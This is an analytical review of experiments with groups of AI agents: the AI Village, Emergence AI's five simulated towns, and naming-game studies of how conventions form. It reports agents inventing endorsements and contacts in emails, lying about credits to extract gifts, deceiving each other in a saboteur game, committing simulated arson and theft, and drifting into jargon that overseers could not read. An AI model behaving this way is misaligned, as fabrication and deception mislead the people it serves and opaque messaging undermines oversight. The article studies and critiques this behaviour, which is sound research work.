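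The next goal casts some doubt on how much the group contributed to this apparent behavioural spread. In November the agents promoted a word puzzle to journalists, and this time no agent had misreported anything to the others beforehand. After five to ten mostly accurate emails, they began to exaggerate anyway. Haiku 4.5 wrote that major healthcare organisations had deployed the puzzle, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up testimonials from teachers. Sonnet 4.5 made false claims from the start, telling one channel's owner that it had followed the channel for years. Probably, then, the group supplied the story about Heifer, while the individual models tended to exaggerate on their own. Each email goes a little further than the last and then becomes part of what the model reads, so the exaggeration builds up, as small leanings do in self-play.

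The other models' emails support this reading. GPT-5 sent seven and also invented endorsements. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven as well, all truthful, even though it had access to the same chat as the Claudes. Reading the claim therefore wasn't enough to make an agent repeat it, though seven emails may have been too few for the claims to grow.

The Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and journalists within two weeks, and most of the emails contained false claims. Only a few dozen arrived, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. The organisers then told the agents to stop sending unsolicited messages, and agents now need approval before they contact people who haven't written to them first.

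Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the reasoning behind the Heifer emails, and wrote in November 2025 that the organisers hadn't noticed any clear case of it in the Village. But when the organisers systematically reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning, they found 64 cases (about one in 1,700) in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so, for example by reporting a fake web address. This figure counts only openly stated intentions, so it would miss all of the Heifer emails, and it is a poor guide to how often the agents wrote false things.

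### The missing spreadsheet

In August 2025, between goals, the agents brainstormed what they could do if people carried out physical tasks for them. Kozobarich describes how Opus 4 proposed an artwork visible from space and Gemini scaled it down to a scavenger hunt. The agents praised each further suggestion and added to it. Within five minutes the plan, which they called the Global Data Mosaic, included buried time capsules, environmental sensors and a launch across 24 time zones, and o3 began a flowchart.

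Two accounts of a missing document differ on whether it existed. In September 2025, the organisers wrote that the agents couldn't find the "Environment Matrix" sheet, which held the project's data, and had asked for help. The organisers couldn't find it either and assumed the agents had imagined it, which the agents took for gaslighting. It turned out that o3 had created the file without naming it. In Kozobarich's article, the agents hallucinated a document, searched for it for a day, and took it for gaslighting when people told them it didn't exist.

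Kozobarich does not name the document or give a date, but these are probably two accounts of one event, since both include the search, the denial and the complaint about gaslighting. The article also quotes an agent's history of the Village, which calls this the moment when agents "first confronted" such a denial. If there had been two such disputes, at least one of the accounts would probably mention both.

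o3's messages fit the organisers' version. In one of them, o3 reports searching for the words "Environment Matrix" and for a link to a sheet from 15 August. Going by the timeline's dates, the agents were still working on the Mosaic that day. An unnamed file would also explain why nobody could find it by title. AI Digest's *Holiday*, the summary of those days, records a similar problem with a form that only o3 could open until a person found the right address.

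The messages aren't proof, though, because they show o3 searching for the sheet but not opening it, and o3 had invented documents before. The summary on o3's page is unreliable on the dates because it starts the search for the 15 August document on 11 August (day 132 of the Village), apparently merging it with an earlier search through versions from July. The organisers' account is still the more credible one, since they wrote it within weeks and were admitting their own mistake. The released transcripts should show whether and when somebody opened the file.

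Whether the sheet existed matters because Kozobarich uses the incident to show that agents may overrule a human correction by appealing to their shared memory. If the sheet existed, the correction was wrong and the agents were right not to accept it, even if their reasons were poor. The organisers had the 93-person list in mind and made the opposite error. The agent that called the incident formative ran on Claude Opus 4.5, which was released three months after the incident, so it can only have known the story from what others had written.

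A game from March 2026 gives better evidence for Kozobarich's point. Twelve agents built a role-playing game together, and each secretly rolled a die every morning. Any agent that rolled a one had to smuggle a reference to an egg into the code, and the others could vote a suspected saboteur out for the day. They voted out one agent that had suffered a technical failure. An organiser confirmed the failure the next day, but the agents let their vote stand, and one recorded in its memory that the agent voted out had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

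### When the group gives up a true belief

Agents in a group can also persuade each other to doubt something true. During the same game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 admitted in a progress update to the chat that it was the saboteur. When Opus 4.5 pointed this out, Sonnet denied having revealed anything. Opus 4.6 produced timestamped logs, but Sonnet insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the chat. Some agents couldn't find the message, and Opus 4.5 apologised for spreading unverified information. By the end of the day, the group had lost confidence in the logs, even though they were correct.

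*The Best Lack All Conviction* (Davis, 2025) describes a similar case from the week when the agents were writing blogs. Davis commented on Opus 4.5's blog, asking whether it was too gullible. Opus 4.5 replied and told the chat at 10:29 in the morning. Twelve minutes later, Sonnet 4.5 said the comment was on its own blog and that it would answer. It found nothing there and reported at 10:54 that the comment didn't seem to exist. Opus 4.5 began to doubt itself, misread the website's display, and concluded that it had never replied. It replied again and published an essay about its supposed hallucination. Around noon, after a reader pointed out that both replies were there, it posted a correction.

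The mix-up started because the Claude agents are bad at telling each other apart. A statement that "Claude" did something stays in the shared context, and agents sometimes attribute it to the wrong Claude even when it includes a version number. Opus 4.1 also took the comment as addressed to itself and wrote its own post in answer. In Act I, agents on Claude 3 Opus supposedly identified with each other as one being. In the Village, Claude models lose track of who is who in a more ordinary way, by misreading a name without ever claiming a shared identity.

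### Comparisons without the group

For most of these incidents, nobody knows what the same model would have done alone, though the organisers have tried a few comparisons. In August 2025, seven agents competed for a week to complete as many games as possible. Agents announced in the chat which games were going well, and others switched to those games and scored more than they would have alone. When the organisers repeated the goal without a shared chat, the agents stuck with whichever game they had tried first. This comparison is the closest the Village has to a solo control, and it shows a clear effect of the chat. The chat also made the contest a poor test of which model plays best, since much of the score depended on noticing what worked for other agents.

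The organisers have also given some of the Village's goals to a single agent, and found it typically about as effective as the whole Village. If that holds up, more agents mostly add cost and conversation. But Tekofsky mentions only "a few experiments" and gives no scores for them or for the repeated gaming goal. The organisers also measured success at the goal, but for studying personas it's more interesting whether a single agent makes the same errors. Someone could run o3 by itself on the event goal a dozen times and count how often it invents a list of contacts and how long it takes to notice.

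In another test, a second copy of Opus 4.5 worked in the Village for four months with a different scaffold, and the organisers noticed no major difference in competence. It would be useful to know whether the two copies also developed the same habits. The Village otherwise has only one instance of each model, with one memory file, which Tekofsky calls a central limitation. The organisers can't tell whether a fresh Gemini 2.5 Pro would also write that its computer is broken, or whether this one did so because of a few unlucky clicks early on.

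There is a little more evidence for o3, which made up the Twitter placeholders when its memory file was fresh. When agents with fresh files had to build personal websites, it also invented a person called Alex Doe and based its site on him. So at least o3's habit of making things up doesn't depend on months of accumulated notes. Several Claude models with separate files exaggerated, which also suggests the behaviour comes from the models, although those agents were reading each other's messages.

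Tekofsky calls the Village's results "existence proofs", not controlled measurements, because they show that something can happen, but another run might go differently. The organisers often make broader claims when describing each model. In November 2025, Tekofsky wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro would get the award for the most honest agent so far. *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, a post from 2026, says that Geminis casually make up data. It also describes the Claudes as the only agents that refused to let a chess program play for them in a tournament, just weeks after they had been inventing endorsements. These accounts differ partly because models of the same family differ. But a model's honesty in emails may also be separate from its honesty in chess games, in which case a single label for the model will mislead.

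### What 2026 has added

In the *HuggingFace Incident* post, the organisers write that agents used to work together by default but now respond in varied ways. Sonnet 4.6, for instance, refused to go along when DeepSeek-V3.2 tried to impose a made-up performance score on another agent. It had also declined to play the saboteur in the egg game, saying that getting caught would keep it from working on the project. But Opus 4.7 immediately accepted a thin proposal from GPT-5.5 for training a leader for the group, apparently because its memory file favoured consensus. DeepSeek-V3.2 is now the bossiest agent in the Village and the one the organisers have most often caught deceiving others.

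The egg game also tested deliberate deception. Tekofsky reports in *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* that only Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 managed to deceive the group, both on their second try. GPT-5.1 forgot to sabotage anything. The rules caused more harm than the saboteurs did, because agents who knew that any of them might be hiding something began to treat odd details as evidence. DeepSeek-V3.2 converted the uneven indentation in GPT-5's code into a string of Es and Gs, which it read as a hidden egg. The agents then voted GPT-5 out.

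By June 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro had relapsed. It was writing about a hostile adversary inside its computer and had produced a "Hostile Environment Manifesto". AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* records that the model often posted nearly identical messages hundreds of times, including "The only way out is to act, not talk. I will wait."

On 22 June, the organisers asked all the other agents to help Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave them access to its screen. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) reports that fifteen agents turned up. Several told Gemini that there was no adversary, talked it out of dismantling its firewall, and suggested simple network tests. The tests worked, and Gemini retracted its theory. According to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, this took nine minutes. The agents then got in each other's way. Several tried to type on Gemini's computer at once, and DeepSeek offered its educational games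 about forty times although others had asked it to stop.

The full correction was still in Gemini's memory file a week later, which seems to contradict the expectation that 38 errors would outweigh a one-line correction. But this correction was longer and included evidence, because Gemini had run the tests itself and written a long retraction. A fairer test would let the same errors build up in two copies of the file, add a person's one-line correction to one and the results of Gemini's own tests to the other, and compare how long each correction lasts. A week is also a short time, given that Gemini had relapsed before. Gemini began to accept goals again but was no better at achieving them, and it now blamed bugs instead of the adversary.

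Harmless habits spread too. Opus 4.7 wrote a bestiary in which it described itself as an owl, and the agents, especially the Claudes, then began to call themselves by their animals. When one agent announces that it is finishing for the day, others tend to do the same. Deliberate attempts to pass on knowledge have worked less well. Agents write guides for newcomers but forget to direct them to the guides. Opus 4.6 built a "memory palace" of 44,363 rooms, but many of the memories in it are distorted or missing.

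More capable agents haven't always had better results with people. In 2025 four agents raised $1,984 for charity, with help from viewers in the chat. In a later campaign for Doctors Without Borders, the agents worried that people wouldn't trust an AI fundraiser and put more effort into proving that the donation links were genuine than into finding donors. A May 2026 AI Village post titled *More capable AI, less money raised* is apparently about this campaign. By the later campaign, the agents had rules against contacting strangers and no audience in the chat, so the difference in results could be due to the conditions as much as to the models.

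The organisers wrote the *HuggingFace Incident* post after OpenAI's report of 26 August 2026 on its agents' hacking of the company Hugging Face. The post lists behaviours that the organisers had already seen in the Village, such as agents appointing themselves leader or dropping the assigned goal. They say the incident surprised them less than it did most people, but concede that they chose the matches in hindsight. The two cases also differ in how agents responded to impossible tasks. OpenAI had about 1,200 instances of two models, many of them on such tasks, and some of those agents turned to hacking. The organisers have asked their agents to reduce global poverty and global suffering, which they also consider impossible, and haven't seen them resort to anything desperate. They suspect that this is because nobody rewards or selects their agents for success. If they are right, the Village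 could run for years without showing what agents do under that kind of pressure.

The organisers say they have more data than they can process. Since June 2026 they have offered researchers over a year of transcripts, and AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* page advertises grants of $1,000 to $6,000 to study them. Outsiders can use the transcripts to count how often an agent exaggerates and trace who first made a false claim, instead of relying on anecdotes the organisers chose. The transcripts still lack control runs of agents working alone.

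## Emergence World: five simulated towns run by different models

The AI Village puts many models into one chat, so it can't show how a group of only Claudes or only Geminis would behave. In spring 2026 the New York company Emergence AI tested this by building five copies of a simulated town, with ten agents in each. Four of the towns each ran on a single model: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast or OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The fifth mixed all four. All five towns had the same rules, agent professions and starting conditions, and each run was to last about 15 days.

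In the Fortune article *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, Angelo (2026) reported that Claude's agents built a stable democracy without crime, while Grok's committed 183 crimes and died out within four days. These figures match the company's. But the company also confirmed more lies in the Claude town than in any other. Its best-known claim, that peaceful Claude agents become coercive around badly behaved agents, is based on how one agent reacted to an arsonist.

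### How a resident stays alive

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) goes well beyond the design of Smallville, the simulated town of 2023. Agents lose energy constantly, and an agent that reaches zero dies permanently. Recharging costs compute credits, the town's currency, and each agent starts with three. To earn more, agents regularly present their recent achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also ask for gifts or steal up to ten credits at a time.

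The scaffold offers more than 120 tools, many of which work only in certain places, such as the library or the police station. Each agent has a log of events, a diary, and a record of its relationships, where it can give another resident one of twenty tags, including rival and romantic partner. Any agent can propose a new rule. If 70% of the agents support it, an administrator program carries it out, which can mean amending the constitution, adding a tool, or creating or removing a resident.

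Three of the tools are for crimes: punching someone, stealing credits and setting a building on fire. The crime figures below come from Emergence AI's first report, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and count only successful uses of these tools. Most of the other figures come from the paper.

| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Votes in favour | Articles added to the constitution | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
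| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 98% | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 55–85% | 12 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (after about 4 days) | 183 | Accounts differ | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0 (within 7 days) | 2 | No votes | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 or 237 | Around 55% | 15 | 12 |

The company's two documents give different crime totals for the mixed town. The first report lists 352 crimes, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237, and nobody explains the difference. The breakdown probably misses some arson, since it lists 28 fires for the agent Flora, while the paper's account of Flora's campaign has 56. The additional 28 fires would account for only about a quarter of the gap.

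Grok's and Gemini's towns both averaged about 46 crimes a day, though Grok's got the more dramatic headlines. Since all ten Gemini agents survived, crime alone can't explain why the Grok agents died. Agents die only when they run out of energy or when the town votes to remove them, so most of the Grok agents probably failed to earn credits and recharge in time, though thefts may have made that harder.

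The GPT-5 mini agents died because they neglected to do what they needed to survive. They committed only two crimes, but this is weak evidence of good behaviour because they did very little. They cast no votes, and three or more of them visited only about a quarter of the buildings. The Claude agents' record is more impressive, because they published 249 posts and rewrote much of their constitution without using the crime tools.

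Akkil and colleagues conclude that such towns settle into a few distinct attractor states. That is hard to establish from five towns when they gave each one a different label. They also applied the label "collapse" only to Grok's town, although their definition, the loss of more than half the population, fits the GPT-5 mini town and the mixed town too.

### Agreement and lies in the Claude town

The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour. Emergence AI describes this as a rubber stamp. The voting rule may hide some dissent, because the proposer counts as a yes and the proposal passes automatically after six more yes votes, so late opponents may never vote. But the effect should be modest. If two of the other nine agents had opposed every proposal and all nine had voted in random order, about a fifth of the recorded votes would still have been against. The Claude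 agents voted this way even though their prompt told them not to simply vote for everything. Agents in the AI Village in 2025 similarly said yes to almost any request.

To look for deception, Akkil and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash screen all 70,489 actions in the five towns, then checked its flags against credit records and other logs. They confirmed 18 of the 29 flags in the Claude town. Typically, an agent that still had credits told several others that it had none and would shut down unless somebody sent it one. The count overstates how often this happened, because the same lie sent to five residents counts as five. The 29 flags came from roughly six episodes, and 11 of the flags concerned experiments in which agents spread false claims to see how the others would respond.

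According to both of the company's documents, the rules forbade deception. "Zero crime" is therefore true only because lying needs no special tool and isn't counted. The Claude agents in the AI Village were also hard-working and prone to false claims.

### Did Claude agents turn coercive?

In its first report, Emergence AI writes that Claude agents "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in the mixed town, and that a safe agent may learn unsafe norms from its neighbours. If so, this behavioural spread would be worrying because a company that tests a model alone would never see it.

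The mixed town had two Claude agents, Kade and Lovely. Lovely committed no violations. Kade committed three in 4,122 actions, all against Flora, who ran on Gemini. By the tenth day, Flora had burned down Kade's home once and the public library twice. Kade threatened Flora and then stole from Flora twice. The paper includes the threat in its breakdown, but threats aren't among the three acts it counts as crimes, so by its definition Kade committed two crimes, both thefts.

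This looks like retaliation. Kade didn't take up the arson it saw around it, and it didn't rob anyone who had left it alone. Nobody burned down Kade's home in the Claude town, so we don't know whether that Kade would have reacted the same way. The company could test this quite easily, because its platform can simulate a single malicious agent. If a scripted arsonist in an otherwise all-Claude town provoked the same thefts, provocation would explain them without any influence from the norms of Gemini or Grok.

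The episode could also be due to chance. Kade took 1,826 actions in the Claude town, so if the others were about as active, the ten of them took around 18,000. Kade and Lovely together took 8,168 actions in the mixed town and had one episode. If Claude agents had such episodes at random, on average once every 8,168 actions in either town, a town of ten would still have none about one time in nine.

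Lying, if anything, changed in the opposite direction. Claude agents deceived the most when they lived only with each other, but none of the deceptions that Akkil and colleagues confirmed in the mixed town came from the Claude agents Kade and Lovely. Two agents are too few to conclude that living with badly behaved neighbours made Claude more honest. But if agents picked up bad norms from their neighbours, we would expect Kade and Lovely to have lied more.

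The Grok agents changed far more than the Claude agents. Violations made up 4.6% of their actions in their own town and only 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a law-abiding majority in the mixed town restrained them. But elsewhere in the paper they contradict this by praising Kade and Lovely for continuing their research in the same town among a "high-violation majority".

A simpler explanation is that Grok's partners stopped retaliating. In the Grok town, each punch or theft tended to provoke another. If each violation provokes 0.9 more on average, an unprovoked punch leads to ten violations, counting the punch itself, compared with one if the victim never retaliates. The rate could fall tenfold without any change in how readily an agent starts a fight. The fall would still be a real effect of the group, and the experiment's best evidence that the group affects behaviour.

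However, part of the drop may come from the professions that Grok happened to get. The three Grok agents in the mixed town were the scientist, the engineer and the intelligence specialist. Flora and Anchor, who were both in the early fights in the Grok town, ran on Gemini in the mixed one. A second mixed town with the models assigned to different professions would help to separate the effect of profession from the effect of mixing the models.

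### Mira and Flora

Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations in the mixed town's breakdown. They had been a couple until Mira ended the relationship. Other agents, concerned about their behaviour, drafted an "agent removal act". ThePrint, drawing on the Guardian, reports that at least 70% voted to remove Mira. Mira voted for its own removal. According to Emergence AI, this was the deciding vote, and Mira called it "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence" in its diary.

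The designers had built most of the elements of this episode into the simulation. They included romance among the relationship tags, urged agents in the prompt to hug, kiss and flirt, and let residents vote to delete each other. After many days of conflict, Mira's context contained a long, dramatic story, and a vote for its own removal was one plausible way to continue it. ThePrint nevertheless retold the vote as a suicide, and Verdict quotes the company describing it as the first recorded case of an AI agent choosing to end itself.

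A researcher could restore the town to the moment before the vote and have Mira vote fifty times, on a proposal that names Mira in half of the trials and another agent in the rest. If Mira voted yes either way, the vote would mostly reflect a habit of approving things. The researcher could also check whether Mira did anything similar in the company's other runs.

Crime in the mixed town eventually levelled off, and the company suggests that mixing models may partly prevent escalation. By then seven of the ten agents were dead, including Mira. Two of the three survivors were apparently Kade and Lovely, who had committed very few violations between them, so the deaths are enough to explain why crime levelled off.

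The survivors then voted to create a new resident called Lux. The administrator program marked the proposal as carried out, but Lux never appeared. The survivors prepared for Lux's arrival over several days, and Kade and Lovely published a welcome letter. Akkil and colleagues list Lux as a "fabricated" agent among their confirmed cases of misinformation, which seems harsh given the administrator program's record. As with the AI Village's missing spreadsheet, the observers may have mistaken a software failure for an invention by the agents.

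### Did the tools cause the crimes?

One independent developer, who has been running a rival world since April 2026 with models from four companies, objects to this kind of design. The developer argues that if agents have an arson tool whose description mentions revenge and chaos, some of them will use it, so the experiment measures the researchers' choice of tools as well as the models. The developer's own world has no destructive tools and mostly offers activities such as building, writing and making music. It had not yet completed a full 30-day cycle when the developer described it, so there are no results to compare yet.

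The prompts that Akkil and colleagues published support this objection. Every agent has to keep up its "influence", and the prompt lists punching and intimidating people as ways to do this, then adds that physical violence is criminal. The arson tool is for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". The researchers say they included these tools to create moral dilemmas.

Some of the professions also encourage trouble. Anchor is officially a conflict mediator, but it is instructed to manufacture conflict and treat complacency as the enemy, and it is encouraged to confront others physically. Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, is instructed to take what it can. The first recorded fight in the Grok town was between these two, and Anchor announced that it would "punch the complacency out". The Grok agents may have been following their descriptions too literally.

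The reply is that every town had the same tools and descriptions, and the rules forbade the crimes everywhere, yet Gemini's agents committed 683 crimes and Claude's committed none. This reply holds for the comparison, since something that is the same in every town can't by itself explain a difference between them. It is less clear what the difference consists of, because the prompt forbids these acts but also presents them as options. Claude may give more weight to the prohibition, or it may recognise that it is being tested, while Gemini may treat the town as a game in which breaking the law is one of the moves. Which of these is true would matter a lot to a bank that wants to give agents access to its accounts.

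Rerunning the towns with neutral tool descriptions, and with punching removed from the list of ways to gain influence, would show how much the wording affects the agents' behaviour. If Gemini's agents still burned buildings, the objection would be much weaker. Some bad behaviour would remain even if the tools were removed altogether, since the Claude agents lied about their credits in ordinary messages.

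Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports the researchers' explanation that the agents had ample time to develop distinct personalities. This doesn't fit the researchers' data very well. Grok's agents were fighting within hours, and five had committed violations by the end of the first day. Claude's agents committed no crimes during the full 15 days.

### One published run, unequal models and a product to sell

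The company ran each town "several" times and reports that the town's general character stayed the same across runs, but it publishes figures from only one representative run per town. It doesn't say exactly how many runs there were or how it chose the representative one. One run per town may be enough to support the broad result that Claude's town was calm and Grok's died out, but it isn't enough for Kade's thefts or Mira's vote, which are single events that may never have happened in the other runs.

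The models also weren't their makers' best. Akkil and colleagues chose "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" versions to save money, and they describe the comparison as matched by cost tier. But Claude Sonnet is Anthropic's middle tier, above the smaller Haiku, and the Grok version doesn't reason before it acts. Some apparent differences in character may therefore be differences in ability, especially for GPT-5 mini, whose agents couldn't keep themselves alive.

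Emergence AI sells businesses agents and software for coordinating them. Its press collection, *Emergence coverage*, shows that it also promotes "neuroformal AI" for chip designers and record scores in verified code generation. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. The first report on the towns ends by calling for formally verified safety architectures as a foundation for all autonomous AI, which is close to what the company sells.

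The recommendation may well be sound, since a program that blocks arson works regardless of what the agent writes. But none of the five towns tested it, and the company could have made the same recommendation even if the Gemini agents had behaved like the Claude agents. The company also had a reason to tell vivid stories, because this experiment drew 47 press pieces and the next drew 42. To its credit, it rejected many of its own deception flags after checking them, and it released the prompts and logs, without which outsiders could not have found most of the problems described here.

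### Larger models and a private jargon

On 29 June 2026 the company started a second experiment with eight towns, described in Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026). It used newer and mostly larger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and added Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. Theft and arson remained possible. The researchers also staged three attacks: a phishing campaign on day 4, a false warning on day 10 that lawmakers planned to shut down leading AI projects, and a hacked search tool on day 13 for reading other residents' diaries. The two experiments therefore differ in too many ways to compare cleanly.

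La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* reports that Grok's town again died out on day four, while all the others lasted at least half the experiment. So the early end of the GPT-5 mini town was probably due to a weak model, but Grok's extinction wasn't limited to the cheaper version. The phishing campaign began the same day but is an unlikely cause. In this experiment the scaffold deleted an agent only after 24 hours at zero, so most of the Grok agents must already have been in trouble when the campaign began.

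The new finding was that agents in some towns increasingly wrote messages the researchers couldn't understand. The share of such messages rose to almost 55% in the Gemini town, about 50% in the GPT town and over 40% in the Claude town, but mostly stayed below 5% for Qwen and Mistral. The researchers could work out what some of the phrases meant. In the GPT town, "clean null" came to mean the verified absence of a signal, and agents used it 863 times. In the mixed town, a "cold read" was an independent check to settle a dispute.

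Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) calls this a secret language, and La Nación's headline says the agents invented it to keep humans out. The figures show only that people couldn't follow it, and outsiders often can't follow specialists' jargon either. To find out where the meanings came from, a researcher could show the messages to a fresh copy of the same model. The phrases would belong to the model's own style if the copy understood them, and would be a real convention created by the group if it didn't.

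The physicist Baronchelli calls this process a transition to a shared vocabulary. In *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2026), he points out that nobody had told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it, and that one agent would introduce a term and others would adopt it. He has studied how this happens for twenty years, mostly in groups with much simpler tasks than running a town.

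## Naming games: how groups of models settle on a convention

In the simplest of these tasks, the naming game, simulated agents meet in pairs and each tries to say the same name as its partner. Earlier studies used small programs with fixed rules as agents. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) used language models instead. Whole groups settled on a single name, even though nobody had told the agents they belonged to a group.

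The game leaves out nearly everything that makes an open chat interesting, including assigned personas and messages between agents. But the researchers know every word each agent has read, and they could run the same group 40 times, whereas Emergence AI published only one run per town.

### How the game works

1. A program picks two agents at random.
2. It shows each agent the rules, the available names in random order, and that agent's last five rounds, including what both players chose and how many points they got.
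3. Each agent picks a name without seeing its partner's choice.
4. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
5. The program adds the result to both agents' memories and picks a new pair.

In the main experiment, 24 agents chose from ten letters. The prompt described a game of 100 rounds between Player 1 and Player 2. It didn't mention a group or a change of partner, and nothing rewarded agreement beyond the pair. The researchers capped each reply at six tokens, which left little room to explain a choice.

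A game with four agents and two names is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose Ada, Bo, Cy and Di can each say M or Q, and each picks the name it has heard most often from its partners, or the one it heard last if there is a tie. This rule is only for illustration, since the real agents received no rule.

| Pairing | What they say | Next choice of Ada, Bo, Cy, Di |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ada and Bo | M and M (match) | M, M, –, – |
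| 2. Cy and Di | Q and Q (match) | M, M, Q, Q |
| 3. Bo and Cy | M and Q | M, Q, M, Q |
| 4. Ada and Cy | M and M (match) | M, Q, M, Q |
| 5. Ada and Bo | M and Q | M, M, M, Q |
| 6. Bo and Cy | M and M (match) | M, M, M, Q |
| 7. Cy and Di | M and Q | M, M, M, M |

After two pairings, the two pairs have agreed on different names. In the third, Bo and Cy each adopt the other's name, so the group is no closer to agreement. The fifth pairing brings the group closer because Ada, who has already heard M twice, keeps it, while Bo switches to it. If the agents remembered only one round and always copied their partner, mismatched pairs would keep swapping names, and the number of agents using each name would never change.

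M had no inherent advantage over Q. If Bo had met Di in the fourth pairing, the rest of the game could have gone the same way with M and Q swapped, leaving all four agents on Q.

### Which name wins

Flint Ashery and colleagues tested groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three Llama models. In all groups except those of Llama 2, the oldest model, nearly every pairing matched by population round 15 (their unit of time for the whole group). Groups of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also agreed at a similar speed, and so did groups with all 26 letters to choose from.

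When the groups could choose any letter of the alphabet, they kept settling on A. But a single Llama 3 agent with an empty memory also overwhelmingly picks A, so the agreement reflects a habit the copies already shared. A convention should depend on what happened in the group, so that it could have turned out differently.

The researchers therefore looked for names that a single agent had no preference between. With no history, all four models chose M and Q about equally often. The table compares these first choices with the outcome of 40 runs per model and gives the number of agents needed to overturn each convention.

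| Model | Chooses M with no history | Groups that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias. The Llama results are striking, especially for Llama 3, whose agents at first chose M slightly less often than Q. The evidence for Claude is much weaker, since a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about one time in twelve. The bias also depends on the names. Llama 3 always chose X over Y and Alice over Bob, but it chose F over J in only 24 of 40 runs, which could easily happen by chance.

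The bias comes from how an agent reacts to its history. A Llama 3.1 agent that had failed with M and then with Q returned to M 85% of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M returned to Q only 45% of the time. If the model treated the names alike, these figures would be equal. With each small advantage for M, other agents hear it more often and the advantage grows, much as small leanings seem to do in self-play.

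Single agents are unbiased only when their history is empty, so it is slightly misleading to say that they have no bias. The researchers measured these reactions by giving the model a history and asking for its next choice, which anyone can do in a one-on-one test. The group determines which histories occur and how often, which is hard to guess in advance. After one round, Llama 3.1 agents were if anything slightly more likely to choose Q, yet every group ended on M.

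Chat training doesn't seem to cause the bias. The base version of Llama 3.1 also developed a bias by its second choice when the names were two random strings. But after a match, it repeated one string only 47% of the time and the other 69%, while the chat model repeated a successful letter at least 99% of the time. Groups of base models might therefore take much longer to agree, or never do so.

Claude's groups are probably the clearest case of a convention in these experiments, because the same agents under the same rules settled on different names. Llama 3's 40 out of 40 looks more like a habit that appears only in groups. Reruns could also help distinguish conventions from habits in open environments, for example by showing whether a second GPT town in Emergence World also came to say "clean null". If Moltbook agents that have never read each other's posts follow the same apparent norm,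 it is probably a habit of the model.

### How a minority overturns a convention

In another experiment, the researchers started with a group in which every agent remembered only one name. They then introduced committed agents, which always said the other name. The last two columns of the table above give the smallest number of committed agents that converted the whole group.

A Llama 2 group abandoned M only when two-thirds of its agents were committed to the other name. In a Llama 3 group that had settled on Q, one committed agent out of 48 was enough to change the convention. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. Claude groups needed five committed agents out of 24, about 21%, whichever name they had started with, which fits their weak preference between the two. Earlier experiments with people found a threshold of about 25%.

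The figures for Llama 3 aren't quite comparable with the others, because its groups were twice as large, remembered three rounds instead of five, and had a different amount of time to change. The researchers also repeated its tests only three times instead of ten.

The short memory probably makes all these conventions easier to overturn. An agent that meets committed agents five times in a row has no record left of the old name, but an agent in the AI Village can carry dozens of notes in favour of an old belief. A researcher could vary the memory from five rounds to 50 to see whether the threshold rises. If it does, the thresholds in the table depend partly on the scaffold.

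In every group, all the ordinary agents ran on the same model. Flint Ashery and colleagues suggest testing groups of different models next. If the names were M and Q, a group of half Claude and half Llama 3 agents would probably settle on M, since Llama 3 leans heavily towards M and Claude hardly leans either way. A test using two names on which the models lean in opposite directions would be more informative. The name favoured by the model that reacts less to a mismatch might then win, even if fewer agents ran on that model.

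### Do the models just recognise the game?

Language models have almost certainly been trained on descriptions of games like this one. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, gave the rules to 14 models and asked each ten times whether the setup resembled anything in social science. They also asked what a player should do after a success and how the game would converge. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. They were worse at predicting the convergence, though many did so correctly.

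Barrie and Törnberg conclude that the agents may be reproducing published findings, and that an observer couldn't tell this apart from spontaneous agreement. They argue that disguising the names wouldn't help much, because a model can still recognise the game's structure. They suggest inventing a completely new game, but admit that researchers would have to care about it.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, point out that the models misidentify the game. When asked whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, the models always answered one player. The usual advice for a game against one player is to stick to the first name that works. If agents did this, the example with four agents would stop changing after the second pairing, with Ada and Bo on M and Cy and Di on Q.

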